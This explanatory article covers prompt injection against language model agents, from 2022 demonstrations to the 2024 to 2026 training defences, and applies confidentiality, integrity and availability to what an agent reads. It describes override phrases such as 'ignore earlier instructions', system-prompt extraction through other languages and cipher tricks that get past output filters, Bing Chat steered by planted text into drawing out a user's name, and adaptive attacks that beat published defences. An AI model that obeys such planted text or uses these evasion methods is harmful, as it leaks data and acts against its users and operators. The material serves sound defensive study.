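# Confidentiality, integrity and availability of what a language model agent reads

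## What an agent reads before it acts, and what the three security properties require

A language model agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The model reads, chooses an action, reads the result, and repeats until it finishes the task. Companies and individuals use agents to answer email, write code, search the web and place orders. Before each action, the agent reads one block of text containing all the information it can act on: its owner's rules and private documents, and whatever strangers wrote in the pages and messages it has opened.

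Computer security has three standard goals for information. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can read it, integrity means that nobody alters it without authority, and availability means that users can get it when they need it. Engineers developed these goals for files, databases and networks, where software can keep instructions separate from the data they process. An agent reads both in one block of text, so a sentence in a stranger's email can work as an instruction. Prompt injection exploits this by planting text in a model's input to make it act against the wishes of its user or operator. People have demonstrated such attacks publicly since 2022.

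### The loop

Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, use a cooking assistant to show the loop at work. A user asks it for a healthy dinner recipe and the ingredients to make it. The agent searches a recipe database, reads the list that comes back, asks the user to pick one, reads the answer, checks the pantry inventory and orders the missing items. Each step is either a message to the user or a tool call, a structured request by the model that the surrounding software carries out. In symbols, the action at step $t$ is

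$$a_t \sim f(\cdot \mid p, \mathrm{Tr}_{t-1}, M_t)$$

where $f$ is the model and $p$ is the user's request. $\mathrm{Tr}_{t-1}$, the trajectory, is the list of earlier actions, each paired with the result that came back. $M_t$ is memory, which persists between sessions: the user's preferences, summaries of old conversations, and the system prompt, meaning the developer's instructions, which stand ahead of the conversation. The tilde means that the model samples its action from a probability distribution, so the same text can lead to different actions on different runs. The model itself keeps nothing from one step to the next. If a fact about the task is missing from the text it receives at step $t$, the agent does not have that fact.

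The formula leaves out the harness, the program around the model, which matters a good deal for security. The model doesn't read $p$, $\mathrm{Tr}$ and $M$ directly. The harness collects, orders and labels them, shortens them to fit, and sends the result to the model. A closer description would be $f(\cdot \mid g(p, \mathrm{Tr}_{t-1}, M_t))$, where $g$ is the harness. The output of $g$ is the decision state, the exact text the model has in front of it just before it chooses.

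The harness has to cut text because the context window, the text a model can read in one call, has a fixed maximum number of tokens. Tokens are units of text, often parts of words, and providers bill by the token. A long task fills the window because every tool result is added to the history, and the harness resends the history at every call. The harness usually handles this by compaction, which means replacing older parts of the history with a shorter summary, often written by the model, or dropping them. The full record may remain on disk, but the agent no longer sees it unless something retrieves it.

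### Who writes the decision state

The essay *"Disregard that!" attacks* uses "context window" to mean everything the model takes in. In a chatbot, the model receives the user's typed question along with a good deal of text the user doesn't see, and these parts have different authors.

| Part of the decision state | Usual author | How a stranger's words get in |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The agent's developer | The harness copies in an outside field, such as a channel topic |
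| User's request | The user | The user pastes text from elsewhere |
| Tool descriptions | The developer, or a third party who publishes the tool | The third party writes the description |
| Memory and summaries | The harness and the model | An earlier session read a stranger's text and stored some of it |
| The agent's earlier messages and tool calls | The model | The model repeats what it read |
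| Tool results | Whoever wrote the page, email or file | Directly |

Most untrusted content, meaning text that someone other than the user or operator could have written, comes in through the last row. He, Wang and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Security of AI Agents* that user input and tool output land in the same context window, which makes integrity a new kind of problem for agents. But every row, including the system prompt, has an entry in the right-hand column.

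One example is OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people run on their own machines and connect to their chat accounts, files and command line. It came out in November 2025 as Clawdbot and took its present name in January 2026. In *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework*, Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu (2026) sorted 470 security advisories filed against it between 31 January and 15 April 2026. They found that the harness puts a file of instructions, any installed "skills" and the earlier conversation into the context window before each call to the model. A skill is a folder of instructions that anybody can publish, and OpenClaw passed its raw text to the model with nothing to separate it from the operator's own words.

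At least one would expect a skill to contain instructions. Four of the advisories concern fields that hardly anyone would think of that way.

According to NIST's *CVE-2026-24764 Detail* (2026), OpenClaw up to version 2026.2.2 could copy the topic and description of a channel in Slack, the workplace chat service, into the system prompt. Anyone who edited the topic was then writing in the place meant for the developer's instructions. Version 2026.2.3 fixed this. OpenClaw also wrote the location of its working folder into the system prompt. GCVE (2026), a public vulnerability database, records that a folder name containing line breaks or invisible formatting characters could break the structure of the prompt and add instructions. OpenClaw has stripped those characters since version 2026.2.15, but folder names made of ordinary words still enter the prompt.

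Attackers could also reach OpenClaw's prompt through links. When a program passed OpenClaw a link to a resource, OpenClaw inserted the link's title and address into the prompt without proper checks, according to Cybersecurity Help's *Code Injection in OpenClaw* (2026), which lists no public exploit for the flaw.

Text in log headers reached the agent less directly. A program that opens a network connection to OpenClaw sends headers, a few lines about itself that include the name of its browser or client. When such a connection closed early, OpenClaw wrote those lines to its log without cleaning them or limiting their length, according to GitLab's *GHSA-g27f-9qjv-22pm* (2026). (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu ascribe the log headers to Sentry, an error-tracking service, but the published advisory concerns OpenClaw's own connection log.) The sender needed no password. If a user later asked the agent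 why something was broken and the agent opened its log to find out, the sender's text entered the decision state.

Eye Security, the company that found this flaw, also tried to exploit it. Its researchers report in *Log Poisoning in OpenClaw* (2026) that they could send almost 14,800 characters this way, enough for a long set of instructions. The agent read the planted text, warned them of a possible prompt injection and did nothing that the text asked. They could not reliably get any other result, though they thought a determined attacker with more time might. The four advisories therefore show that outsiders' text could reach the context window, in two cases inside its most trusted part, but not how often an agent would have obeyed it.

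Suwansathit and colleagues trace all four to one assumption. The programmers treated these fields as information, which is correct in ordinary software, and did not consider that somebody could write the information to look like a command. The official vulnerability records are consistent with this explanation. They classify the Slack flaw as code injection and, in NIST's *CVE-2026-27001* (2026), the folder flaw as command injection. Both categories predate language models and cover programs that execute a string they should only have handled as data.

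### Role labels are more tokens

Model providers let developers mark each message with a role, such as system, user or assistant, but nothing in the input forces the model to respect those roles. Software combines the messages and their role marks into a single sequence of tokens. The model has no separate channel indicating how trustworthy each passage is. Through training, it tends to give text marked as system more weight than text from a web page, but other text in the sequence can work against that tendency. MITRE (2026), an American research organisation, describes a demonstration by the security company HiddenLayer in which a malicious web page contained instructions that abused OpenClaw's control tokens.

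A genuine mark can also be wrong, because the harness decides which mark a passage gets. OpenClaw lets one agent session send messages to another. Providers' interfaces expect turns to alternate between user and assistant, so the harness stored these messages under the role "user", and according to GitLab's *GHSA-w5c7-9qqw-6645* (2026) it kept no record of their origin. Anyone who could influence one agent, such as through a web page, could then reach a second agent with the authority of the second agent's own user. The fix kept the "user" role but added a separate record of whether a message came from an outside user, another session or the system itself. When the harness rebuilds the history, it now puts a short note before messages from another session. Other software can rely on the record, but the model receives the note as ordinary tokens and may ignore it.

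Two months later, much the same mistake turned up in another part of the program. Output from background programs, which OpenClaw was supposed to treat as low-trust, could enter the conversation as trusted system events, according to GitLab's *GHSA-gfmx-pph7-g46x* (2026). A role label is therefore evidence of which part of the harness handled a passage, but only weak evidence of who wrote it.

### The attacker

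The attacker throughout is someone who can write content that the agent will fetch but cannot touch the model, the harness or the user's messages. The attacker can send an email, edit a web page or publish a document, and then has to wait for the agent to read it. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 128 papers, calls this attacker the external adversary, the most constrained of its three attackers and a highly realistic one. The other two can type into the agent's input or reach its internals, for example by planting a backdoor in the model.

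What counts as a threat depends on who the attacker is. In 2024, He and colleagues assumed that the attackers were the agent's own users, so they focus more on users who corrupt a shared model or access each other's sessions. An external attacker has fewer ways in. The best known is indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker plants instructions in content the agent fetches. Kim and colleagues add false data that contains no instructions, such as a wrong value in a financial record, and deceptive descriptions of third-party tools. An external attacker also receives nothing directly, so getting private data out (exfiltration) requires the agent or the software around it to send something.

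### An email assistant and three ways to fail

Suppose a company gives an employee an email assistant that can search the mailbox, read messages and send them. In the morning the employee tells the assistant never to email anyone outside the company. This is a standing rule, a trusted instruction meant to govern later actions. Later the employee asks the assistant to compare a draft contract, which includes a confidential price, with a long email thread from a stranger who says he represents the supplier. The decision state now holds the rule, the contract and the thread.

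Confidentiality of the decision state requires that nothing in it reaches a person who has no right to it. The assistant fails if text in the thread leads it to write the price into a reply to the stranger. It also fails if it puts the price in a web address that some program then opens, because opening the address sends the price out even if no email is sent.

Integrity here requires that untrusted content serve as material for the task without being able to set the task, change the rules or pass for someone else's statement. In a file system, integrity means that nobody changes the data without permission, which a checksum can confirm. That definition doesn't cover the attack in the example, because the stranger adds words next to the rule and the contract without changing either. The thread must still influence the answer, since the employee asked for a comparison that depends on its contents.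 The assistant fails if the thread contains planted text in the style of a note from the legal department and the assistant tells the employee that the company's lawyers have approved the new terms.

Availability requires that the agent have the legitimate instructions and data when it chooses an action, and enough budget left to finish. The thread may be so long that the harness compacts the conversation and the summary omits the morning's rule because it is old. The assistant then emails an outsider because the rule against it is no longer in its context. Or the thread may use up the day's token allowance, so the employee gets no comparison.

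(The employee typed the rule into the conversation, and that detail matters. A harness normally sends the system prompt afresh at each call, whereas the conversation is the part that compaction shortens.)

One of these failures often leads to another. Kim and colleagues describe how an agent that follows the wrong instructions can go on to leak data, corrupt it or use up resources, and in the example the stranger gets the price by first redirecting the assistant. Each failure can also happen alone. He and colleagues describe a confidentiality failure without an attacker, in which the model generates the wrong file name and sends a sensitive document to a recipient who lacks clearance for it. A flood needs no planted instruction, so a filter that looks for malicious commands will not catch a thread that is merely long. The lost rule is hard to classify because it begins with a shortage of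 room and ends with the agent doing something forbidden. Some researchers class it under integrity, using the name policy-carriage integrity.

Real software has had minor versions of these problems. Some OpenClaw users list the people whose Slack messages their agent may read. Before version 2026.4.2, when a listed person replied in a thread, the agent could also receive messages in that thread from people not on the list, according to GitLab's *GHSA-7hrg-5w46-5r2x* (2026). GitLab's *CVE-2026-27576* (2026) concerns an availability flaw, a missing check on prompt size that meant oversized text could slow a session and increase costs. The flaw could not be reached directly from a remote system in the default setup, so the external attacker would have needed another opening to use it.

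### Contextual security, and a rival set of properties

Kim and colleagues apply the three properties to the whole agent, which is broader than the decision state. In their account, confidentiality covers passwords and keys, memory, users' data, system prompts and the model's parameters. Integrity covers both data and the order of actions, in the agent and in the systems it acts on, and availability includes protection against attacks that use up tokens. The emphasis has moved since 2024, when He and colleagues discussed availability mainly in terms of the host computer's processors and memory.

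Kim and colleagues then add a fourth goal, contextual security, which requires the agent's context to stay in line with the task the user intended. It governs which pieces of text may enter the context and which take priority when they conflict. The idea comes from contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that considers a flow of information proper when it fits the norms of the setting. For example, a patient's diagnosis may go to a doctor but not to an employer. Kim and colleagues concede that such norms are hard to write down for agents, because agents' inputs are open-ended, and they cite a position paper that finds much of the work invoking contextual integrity oversimplified. Contextual security also overlaps heavily with integrity as defined above for the decision state, but it adds a check on whether the task needs a passage before that passage enters the context. For the email assistant,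 that might mean leaving the confidential price out of the context while it reads the stranger's thread.

Siu, He and colleagues, whose cooking assistant appeared above, go further and build their scheme on context. In their view, no action is secure or insecure in itself. The same instruction to delete a file may be routine tidying when it comes from the user and sabotage when it comes from a web page. Similarly, forwarding the contract to a colleague in accounts is ordinary work if the employee asked the email assistant to do it. If the instruction came from the stranger's thread, it is a security failure, even though the contract never left the company. A filter that checks only the action cannot tell these cases apart, so it must either block useful work or let attacks through.

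Siu and colleagues therefore require four properties to hold at every step:

- Task alignment: the user's objective is one the agent may pursue, and the run so far still serves it. A cooking assistant that starts browsing for pans has drifted.
- Action alignment: the next action serves the objective. Looking up medical records does not help to suggest a recipe.
- Source authorization: the instructions that the agent follows come from authenticated sources.
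- Data isolation: data moves only where permissions allow. One user's grocery budget must not turn up in an answer to another user.

The third property cannot be absolute, since a user may tell the agent to follow a recipe from a website, and the recipe is then a set of instructions from an unauthenticated source. Siu and colleagues handle this with an exception. Write $H_a = 1$ when the action serves the user's objective, $s$ for the source of an instruction that the agent followed, and $S_{auth}$ for the set of authenticated sources. Their definition of a secure action includes, among its conditions,

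$$H_a = 1 \quad\text{and}\quad (s \in S_{auth} \ \text{or}\ H_a = 1).$$

The bracket is redundant because it holds whenever the first condition does, whoever $s$ is. This undercuts their claim that each of the four properties is individually necessary. It also conflicts with one of their examples, in which a recipe page tells the assistant which stored payment card to use. They call this a violation because only the user should choose the card, but they grant that the purchase serves the user's objective. With $H_a = 1$, the formula allows the page's instruction. The example seems right and the formula too weak. The scheme also needs to explain which choices a user hands over with a task and which the user keeps.

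Source authorization is also difficult to check in practice, because doing so requires determining which passage in the context window caused the action, and a neural network does not supply that information. Siu and colleagues define an ideal function that would identify the passage, much as cryptographers define an ideal protocol before looking for a real one, and they present existing defences as approximations of that function.

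Data isolation corresponds closely to confidentiality, and the other three properties each cover part of integrity. None of the four corresponds to availability. Siu and colleagues list only violations of confidentiality and integrity as attacker goals, and in their formula for the agent loop, the model receives the entire request, trajectory and memory at every step, as if these always fit in the context window.

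## Leaked system prompts and planted instructions, 2022 to 2023

On 11 September 2022 the data scientist Riley Goodside posted examples in which GPT-3, OpenAI's commercial language model, abandoned its task to follow instructions in the text it was processing. Goodside's prompt asked for a translation from English to French, but the sentence to translate contained an instruction to ignore that request and output a taunt. The model output the taunt, even after Goodside added a warning that the text might contain such tricks and an instruction to translate it anyway.

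The next day, the software developer Simon Willison named the attack "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022). Preamble, an AI security company, had already reported the flaw privately to OpenAI on 3 May, as it recounts in *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022).

On 15 September a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer any tweet about remote work. People got it to threaten the US president and to accuse a senator of being a serial killer. One person got it to reveal its instructions, which were to be positive about remote work and to write as "we". The bot failed on both integrity and confidentiality, though the leaked instructions had little value.

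### The comparison with SQL injection

Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an old attack on databases. SQL is the language programs use to query a database. A vulnerable program builds each query by adding text that a user typed, such as a username, to the start of a command. A quotation mark in the right place in the username can end the data early, so that the database runs the text after it as a command, such as one that deletes the table of users. Applications built on GPT-3 similarly appended whatever the user typed to the developer's instructions and sent the model both as one string.

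Databases can prevent this with parameterised queries. The program sends the command with a placeholder and supplies the username separately, so the database treats the username as a value whatever it contains. Willison hoped that model providers would offer something similar, with one field for instructions and another for data. One of OpenAI's models already had two such fields, but text in the data field could still redirect it. In April 2023 Willison added that this kind of separation seemed extremely hard, and perhaps impossible, with the model designs of the time.

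The fix for SQL injection does not work for prompt injection, because it corrects a mistake in syntax and an injected prompt contains no such mistake. Willison quotes another programmer making this point in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* (2022). Any sentence in any human language is valid input to a model, so a defence has no grammar to enforce. Willison also argues that a defence that works 99% of the time is not good enough in security, because somebody will find an exploit in the remaining 1%. Each new version of the model may interpret prompts differently, so the developer has to test the defence again.

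Three years later the UK's National Cyber Security Centre took much the same view. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C (2025), one of its technical directors, calls comparing the two dangerous because engineers who accept the comparison will expect a complete fix. He suggests thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that can be tricked into using its privileges on behalf of someone who lacks them. Engineers can fix this flaw in an ordinary program, but David C expects that with a model they can only make the trick less likely to work and limit what a tricked model can do. Willison's analogy is therefore accurate about how the vulnerability arises but misleading about how to fix it.

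### Goal hijacking and prompt leaking

Perez and Ribeiro (2022), in *Ignore Previous Prompt*, were among the first to measure prompt injection. They distinguished goal hijacking, in which the attacker makes the model print a sentence the attacker chose, from prompt leaking, in which the attacker makes it print the developer's instructions. Goal hijacking is a failure of integrity, and prompt leaking is a failure of confidentiality.

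Perez and Ribeiro tested attacks on 35 prompts from OpenAI's page of example applications. They built the attacks from interchangeable parts: a command to ignore what came before, a row of characters to mark a break, and, for hijacking, the target sentence. Hijacking succeeded in 58.6% of attempts and leaking in 23.6% against text-davinci-002, the most vulnerable of the five GPT-3 versions they tried. Hijacking rates for the other four ranged from 13.8% to 30.5%.

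Small changes in wording had a large effect, especially on leaks. Telling the model to print its prompt worked 2.9% of the time, while telling it to spell-check the prompt worked 12.1%. Adding the word "instead" to the spell-check request nearly doubled that rate, to 23.6%. For hijacking, adding a row of ten separator characters raised the rate from 43.6% to 58.6%, and using a harmless target sentence raised it further, to 70%. Perez and Ribeiro chose the best wordings on the same 35 prompts they used to measure these rates, so a fresh set of prompts might have given lower figures. But a real attacker can keep trying new wordings until one works.

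### Bing Chat, and how to tell a real prompt from an invented one

Microsoft presented Bing Chat, a chatbot in its search engine, on 7 February 2023. The next day a Stanford student, Kevin Liu, extracted its system prompt, according to Ars Technica's *AI-powered Bing Chat spills its secrets via prompt injection attack [Updated]* (2023). Liu told the chatbot to ignore its earlier instructions and show the text above the conversation. The chatbot's reply included its internal name, Sydney, and a rule against disclosing that name. Another rule, quoted by Willison (2023), required Sydney to refuse requests for its rules because they were "confidential and permanent".

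At first nobody outside Microsoft could be sure that the text was real. Language models readily make up plausible documents, and The Decoder's *Student hacks new Bing chatbot search aka "Sydney"* warned that the model might have invented all of it. Liu's main evidence was that the chatbot recited similar text each time. On 14 February a Microsoft spokesperson confirmed that the prompt was genuine, according to an Ars Technica update. Ars Technica also reported that Liu's original method had stopped working by then, but that a different method had revealed the prompt again.

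Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito (*Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models*, 2023) based a systematic test on the kind of consistency Liu had noticed. They ran it on prompts they already knew, so they could check the answers. The 853 test prompts came from three collections: instructions written by a language model, opening messages shared by ChatGPT users, and role descriptions like those developers write. They wrote five attack queries by hand and had GPT-4 paraphrase them into 100 more. Running all 105 against one hidden prompt cost less than a dollar on GPT-4, but they used only the best 15 on that model to save money over thousands of prompts.

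This produces many candidate texts, and the attacker has to pick one. A real prompt should come back in much the same words each time, while an invented one will probably change from query to query. Zhang and colleagues trained a small separate model, using 16,000 extractions for which they knew the right answer, to estimate how much of the hidden prompt a candidate contains, given the other candidates. The attacker keeps the candidate with the highest estimate.

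They counted a guess as an approximate match if it recovered at least 90% of the hidden prompt:

$$\frac{|\mathrm{LCS}(h, e)|}{|h|} \ge 0.9$$

Here $h$ is the hidden prompt, $e$ is the extracted text, and lengths are in tokens. LCS is the longest common subsequence, the longest series of tokens that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. A stricter measure required every sentence of the prompt to appear word for word in $e$.

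The attack recovered between 68% and 95% of prompts by the looser measure, depending on the model. On GPT-4, it recovered 86% by the looser measure and 63% by the stricter one. Guesses that the estimator rated as high-confidence were right more than 90% of the time for nearly all the models examined. The attack worked even on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and the Llama 2 chat models, which mark where the system prompt ends and the user's text begins. Zhang and colleagues report that more capable models leaked slightly more, but the correlation was only 0.28 across eleven models, which could easily be due to chance.

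Unlike these models, commercial services had instructions to keep their prompts secret, so Zhang and colleagues asked for the prompts in another language. Bing Chat revealed its prompt in Japanese after the same request in English failed, probably because a filter was checking for the English text. In a 2024 revision, they did the same to Claude 3 Sonnet and compared the result with a version of its system prompt that was already public. The extracted text was close to the public version but lacked three of its sentences and included a new one. The differences were the same in every language they tried, which suggests that the prompt had changed since its publication. For services whose prompts nobody has published, agreement between languages is good evidence that the extracted text is accurate, but not proof, since a model could repeat the same error each time.

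Filtering the output did not solve the problem either. Zhang and colleagues tested a filter that returned nothing whenever an answer shared five consecutive words with the prompt. It cut the original attack's success rate to zero on the three models they checked. They then told the models to put a symbol between the words, which an attacker could remove afterwards, or to encrypt the answer with a simple cipher. The filter still protected only Alpaca-7B, which couldn't follow such instructions and leaked almost nothing. Llama 2's largest chat model leaked between 68% and 80% of its prompts, nearly always by the symbol method.

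### System prompts stop being secrets

If a determined user can usually get the system prompt, developers are better off assuming that it will leak. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes lists of common software risks, gives this advice in *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*. OWASP says that a system prompt is not a secret and should not serve as a security control. It advises developers to keep passwords and keys out of the prompt and to enforce permissions in ordinary software outside the model.

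One of OWASP's examples is a bank whose chatbot has a daily transaction limit of $5,000 in its prompt. If the bank relies on the chatbot to enforce the limit, a customer who gets the chatbot to ignore that instruction can exceed it. Learning the figure alone gains a customer little. OWASP adds that users can work out many of the rules by watching what the chatbot refuses to do, so hiding the exact wording achieves little.

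The 2026 edition of OWASP's list renamed this entry "hidden context exposure" and extended it to any text the user does not normally see, according to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*. That text includes tool descriptions and retrieved documents. SecureFlag, a security training company, advises developers to assume that attackers can discover all of it.

This advice is easy to follow for a password, because an ordinary program can hold the password and use it for the model. It helps much less with the email assistant's draft contract. The assistant can't compare a contract it hasn't read, so the confidential price has to be in the decision state at some point. Attackers have since extracted this kind of data from deployed assistants, for example through links and images.

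### Instructions planted in fetched content

In most of these attacks the person typing was the attacker, and the usual victim was the company that ran the service. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, considered an external attacker, whose victim is the user, and gave indirect prompt injection its name. An attack goes as follows:

1. The attacker writes instructions into something that an application is likely to fetch, such as a web page, an email or a comment in published code. The text may be invisible to human readers.
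2. A user makes an ordinary request, such as asking for a summary of the page.
3. The application fetches the content and places it in the context window with the developer's instructions and the user's request.
4. The model follows the planted instructions as though they were part of its task.
5. It then makes a tool call that serves the attacker, or gives the user a misleading answer.

The planted text can be short, because it can tell the model to fetch longer instructions from elsewhere. Greshake and colleagues tried such attacks on Bing Chat and on test applications they had built with OpenAI's models and simulated tools for search, email and memory. They grouped the harms into six kinds. The last column gives the security property that fails most directly.

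| Harm | Example they demonstrated | Property |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Bing Chat drew out a user's name in small talk, then offered a link with the name scrambled into it | Confidentiality |
| Fraud | Bing Chat told the user they had won a gift card and must verify their account | Integrity |
| Malware | An email application forwarded the planted text to the user's contacts | Integrity |
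| Intrusion | An application saved the planted text to memory and obeyed it again in a later session | Integrity |
| Manipulated content | Bing Chat denied that Albert Einstein had won a Nobel Prize | Integrity |
| Loss of availability | Bing Chat timed out while working through pointless tasks | Availability |

In the first example, the planted text only instructed Bing Chat to persuade the user without raising suspicion. The model generated the small talk itself, and when the user said he was a journalist, it responded with a question about whether he wrote under his real name. At that time, Bing Chat ended a session if the user typed a known attack, but it did not apply the same check to text from a web page.

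Greshake and colleagues did not measure success rates, but they said that the first drafts of their attacks often worked, even with spelling mistakes, which suggests the attacks were easy. They ran the Bing Chat tests on pages stored on their own computers to avoid planting attacks on the public web. Their attacks on GitHub Copilot, which suggests code to programmers, were much less effective inside larger projects.

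Greshake and colleagues spent about a page of the paper on availability, describing five attacks on Bing Chat. Besides giving the model pointless tasks, they had it begin each sentence with a marker that signals the end of a text, which often left the user with links and no answer. They told it not to search, which often worked. They had it replace the letters of its search terms with lookalikes from other alphabets, so that the search returned nothing useful and the model sometimes made up an answer and cited an irrelevant page. They also had it insert invisible characters throughout the search results before reading them, which was slow and also led to made-up answers. They pointed out that limiting input length would not stop such attacks, since a short instruction to repeat something can create a lot of work.

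All five depend on the model obeying planted text, so each begins as a failure of integrity. None works by filling the context window until a standing rule drops out. OWASP's 2025 list ranked excessive resource use last of ten risks. It had risen to sixth by August 2026, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*.

The success rates from 2022 and 2023 were measured on models that providers have since replaced, so they are not reliable estimates for current agents. The attack that Greshake and colleagues described is still possible, as the OpenClaw advisories show. Prompt injection was again first on OWASP's list in 2026, although Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that recorded incidents are relatively few.

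Early proposals for defence ran into a difficulty that remains. Greshake and colleagues considered having a second model remove instructions from fetched text before the main model reads it. A model capable enough to recognise a disguised instruction may also follow it, and a simpler model may miss it. In September 2022, Willison had already published an example in which the planted text included a sentence addressed to the detector, and the detector reported that no injection had taken place. Developers have since tried to train models to ignore instructions in fetched text. In April 2023, Willison proposed dividing the work between two models and keeping untrusted text away from the one that can use tools.

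## Training models to separate instructions from data, 2024 to 2026

A planted instruction does harm only if the model acts on it, so the most direct defence of integrity is a model that reads fetched text without following instructions in it. Since 2024, researchers and developers have tried to achieve this mainly through training. Tokens do not show who wrote them, so these methods have to add that information to the input, teach the model to use it, or both.

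As a test case, the employee could ask the email assistant to summarise the supplier's thread when one message contains a planted request to forward the draft contract. A correct agent writes the summary without forwarding the contract.

### Marks, reserved tokens and preferences

In *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024), Hines, Lopez and colleagues at Microsoft proposed spotlighting, which requires no training. The harness alters untrusted text before it enters the context window, and the system prompt explains the alteration. In the simplest version, the harness puts a delimiter, such as a pair of angle brackets, at each end of the text. Another version replaces every space with an unusual character, so that "the price has changed" becomes "the^price^has^changed", and the system prompt tells the model never to follow instructions in text that looks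 like this. The most drastic version encodes the whole text in Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits that only capable models can read reliably.

Delimiters are the weakest of these marks because an attacker who guesses them can close the marked region early, as a quotation mark ends the username early in SQL injection. A mark between all the words is harder to escape. Both methods still depend on the model following the system prompt's explanation of the marks, which is itself only text. Nor can marks restore a standing rule that compaction has deleted.

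StruQ deals with forged delimiters and adds training. Chen, Piet and colleagues (2024), in *StruQ*, reserved a few tokens that only the harness may insert, to show where the instruction, the data and the response begin. A filter deletes any copy of them from incoming data. They then fine-tuned a model, meaning that they trained it further on examples, some of which had an extra instruction planted in the data. Write $s$ for the real instruction, $d$ for the data, $s'$ for the planted instruction and $y$ for the right answer to $s$. For such an example, training minimises

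$$-\log p_\theta(y \mid s,\, d + s')$$

which means adjusting the model's parameters $\theta$ until the right answer becomes likely despite the planted instruction. For the email assistant, the input would be the request for a summary plus the thread with the planted request in it, and the target would be a plain summary.

StruQ shows the model only what it should have written. SecAlign, from Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2024), also shows it what it should not have written. Each training example has an input $x$ containing a planted instruction, a preferred answer $y_w$ that does the user's task, and a rejected answer $y_l$ that obeys the planted text. The training method, direct preference optimisation, minimises

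$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

$\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy from before training. $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the comparison counts. The quantity shrinks when the preferred answer's probability, relative to the frozen copy, rises more than the rejected answer's. In the example, $y_w$ is the summary and $y_l$ is a reply agreeing to forward the contract.

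OpenAI's instruction hierarchy ranks sources instead of sorting text into instructions and data. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) ranks the system prompt highest, followed by the user's messages, the model's own output, and tool results. When two instructions conflict, the model should follow the higher-ranked one. When they are compatible, it should follow both, so if the employee wants the summary in French and the system prompt doesn't rule that out, the model should write it in French.

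For compatible instructions, Wallace and colleagues split a request into parts, placed the parts at different priority ranks, and trained the model to answer as it would have answered the whole request. For conflicting instructions, they trained it to answer as if the lower-ranked instruction were absent. They simplified the rule for tool results by treating every instruction in them as one to ignore. If an email assistant is asked to summarize a message that contains a planted instruction, the target is the summary it would have written without that instruction. This simplification is a drawback when users want an agent to act on what a message says.

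### AgentDojo

AgentDojo, a test environment that Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues published in 2024, measures usefulness and security in the same runs, because a model that ignored every email would never follow a planted instruction but would be useless as an email assistant. It has 97 user tasks in four simulated settings: an office suite, a chat workspace, a bank and a travel service. Pairing user tasks with attackers' goals gives 629 security test cases.

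In one task, the user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file. The agent has to take the payee and the amount from the file. In the attacked version, an attacker plants text meant to make the agent send them money as well. Ordinary code then checks the simulated bank account to see which payments the agent made.

Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when nobody attacks it. Utility under attack is the share of attacked cases in which it completes the user's task and does nothing for the attacker. The attack success rate is the share of attacked cases in which the attacker achieves their goal. Suppose a user asks the agent to pay a bill, and planted text tells it to send money to the attacker. If the agent makes both payments, the attack has succeeded. If it notices the planted text and stops work, it has resisted the attack, but its utility under attack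 still falls because the bill remains unpaid.

AgentDojo comes with ready-made attacks, and researchers can add their own. Many tested their proposed defences only against the ready-made attacks or other collections of known attacks, and the defences did well.

### The Attacker Moves Second

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 published defences, adapting their methods to each one. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The attack success rates originally reported for most of the 12 were near zero. As few as 1% of AgentDojo's ready-made attacks succeeded against Spotlighting and against prompt sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. The reported rate for Meta SecAlign, a 2025 successor to SecAlign, was 2%.

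Ten of the defences target prompt injection wholly or in part:

| Defence | How it works | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks text by source | Above 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request at the end | Above 95% |
| StruQ | Reserved tokens and fine-tuning | 100% of cases tested |
| Meta SecAlign | Preference training | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | A separate detector screens the text | Above 90% for each |
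| PIGuard | A separate detector screens the text | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text distracts a second model from repeating a secret | Bypassed in every case |
| MELON | Reruns the agent on a harmless task and looks for the same tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the defence |

The remaining two, RPO and Circuit Breakers, are meant to stop jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get forbidden output. Adaptive attacks succeed against both defenses at least 96% of the time.

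(Nasr and colleagues describe Spotlighting as putting delimiters around the trusted text, whereas Hines and colleagues mark the untrusted text. Their result therefore bears mainly on the delimiter version, and leaves open how the encoded version would have done.)

Nasr and colleagues used four kinds of adaptive attack, all of which try a text, score the outcome and revise the text. Gradient attacks use the target model's internal calculations to choose changes, and the researchers found them unreliable on language models. Reinforcement learning attacks train an attacking model by rewarding success. Search attacks keep the most promising texts and use a model to vary them. For the fourth kind, human attack, the researchers ran an online competition with more than 500 participants. On a subset of scenarios where they compared search with human attack, search succeeded in 69% and the participants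 collectively succeeded in all of them.

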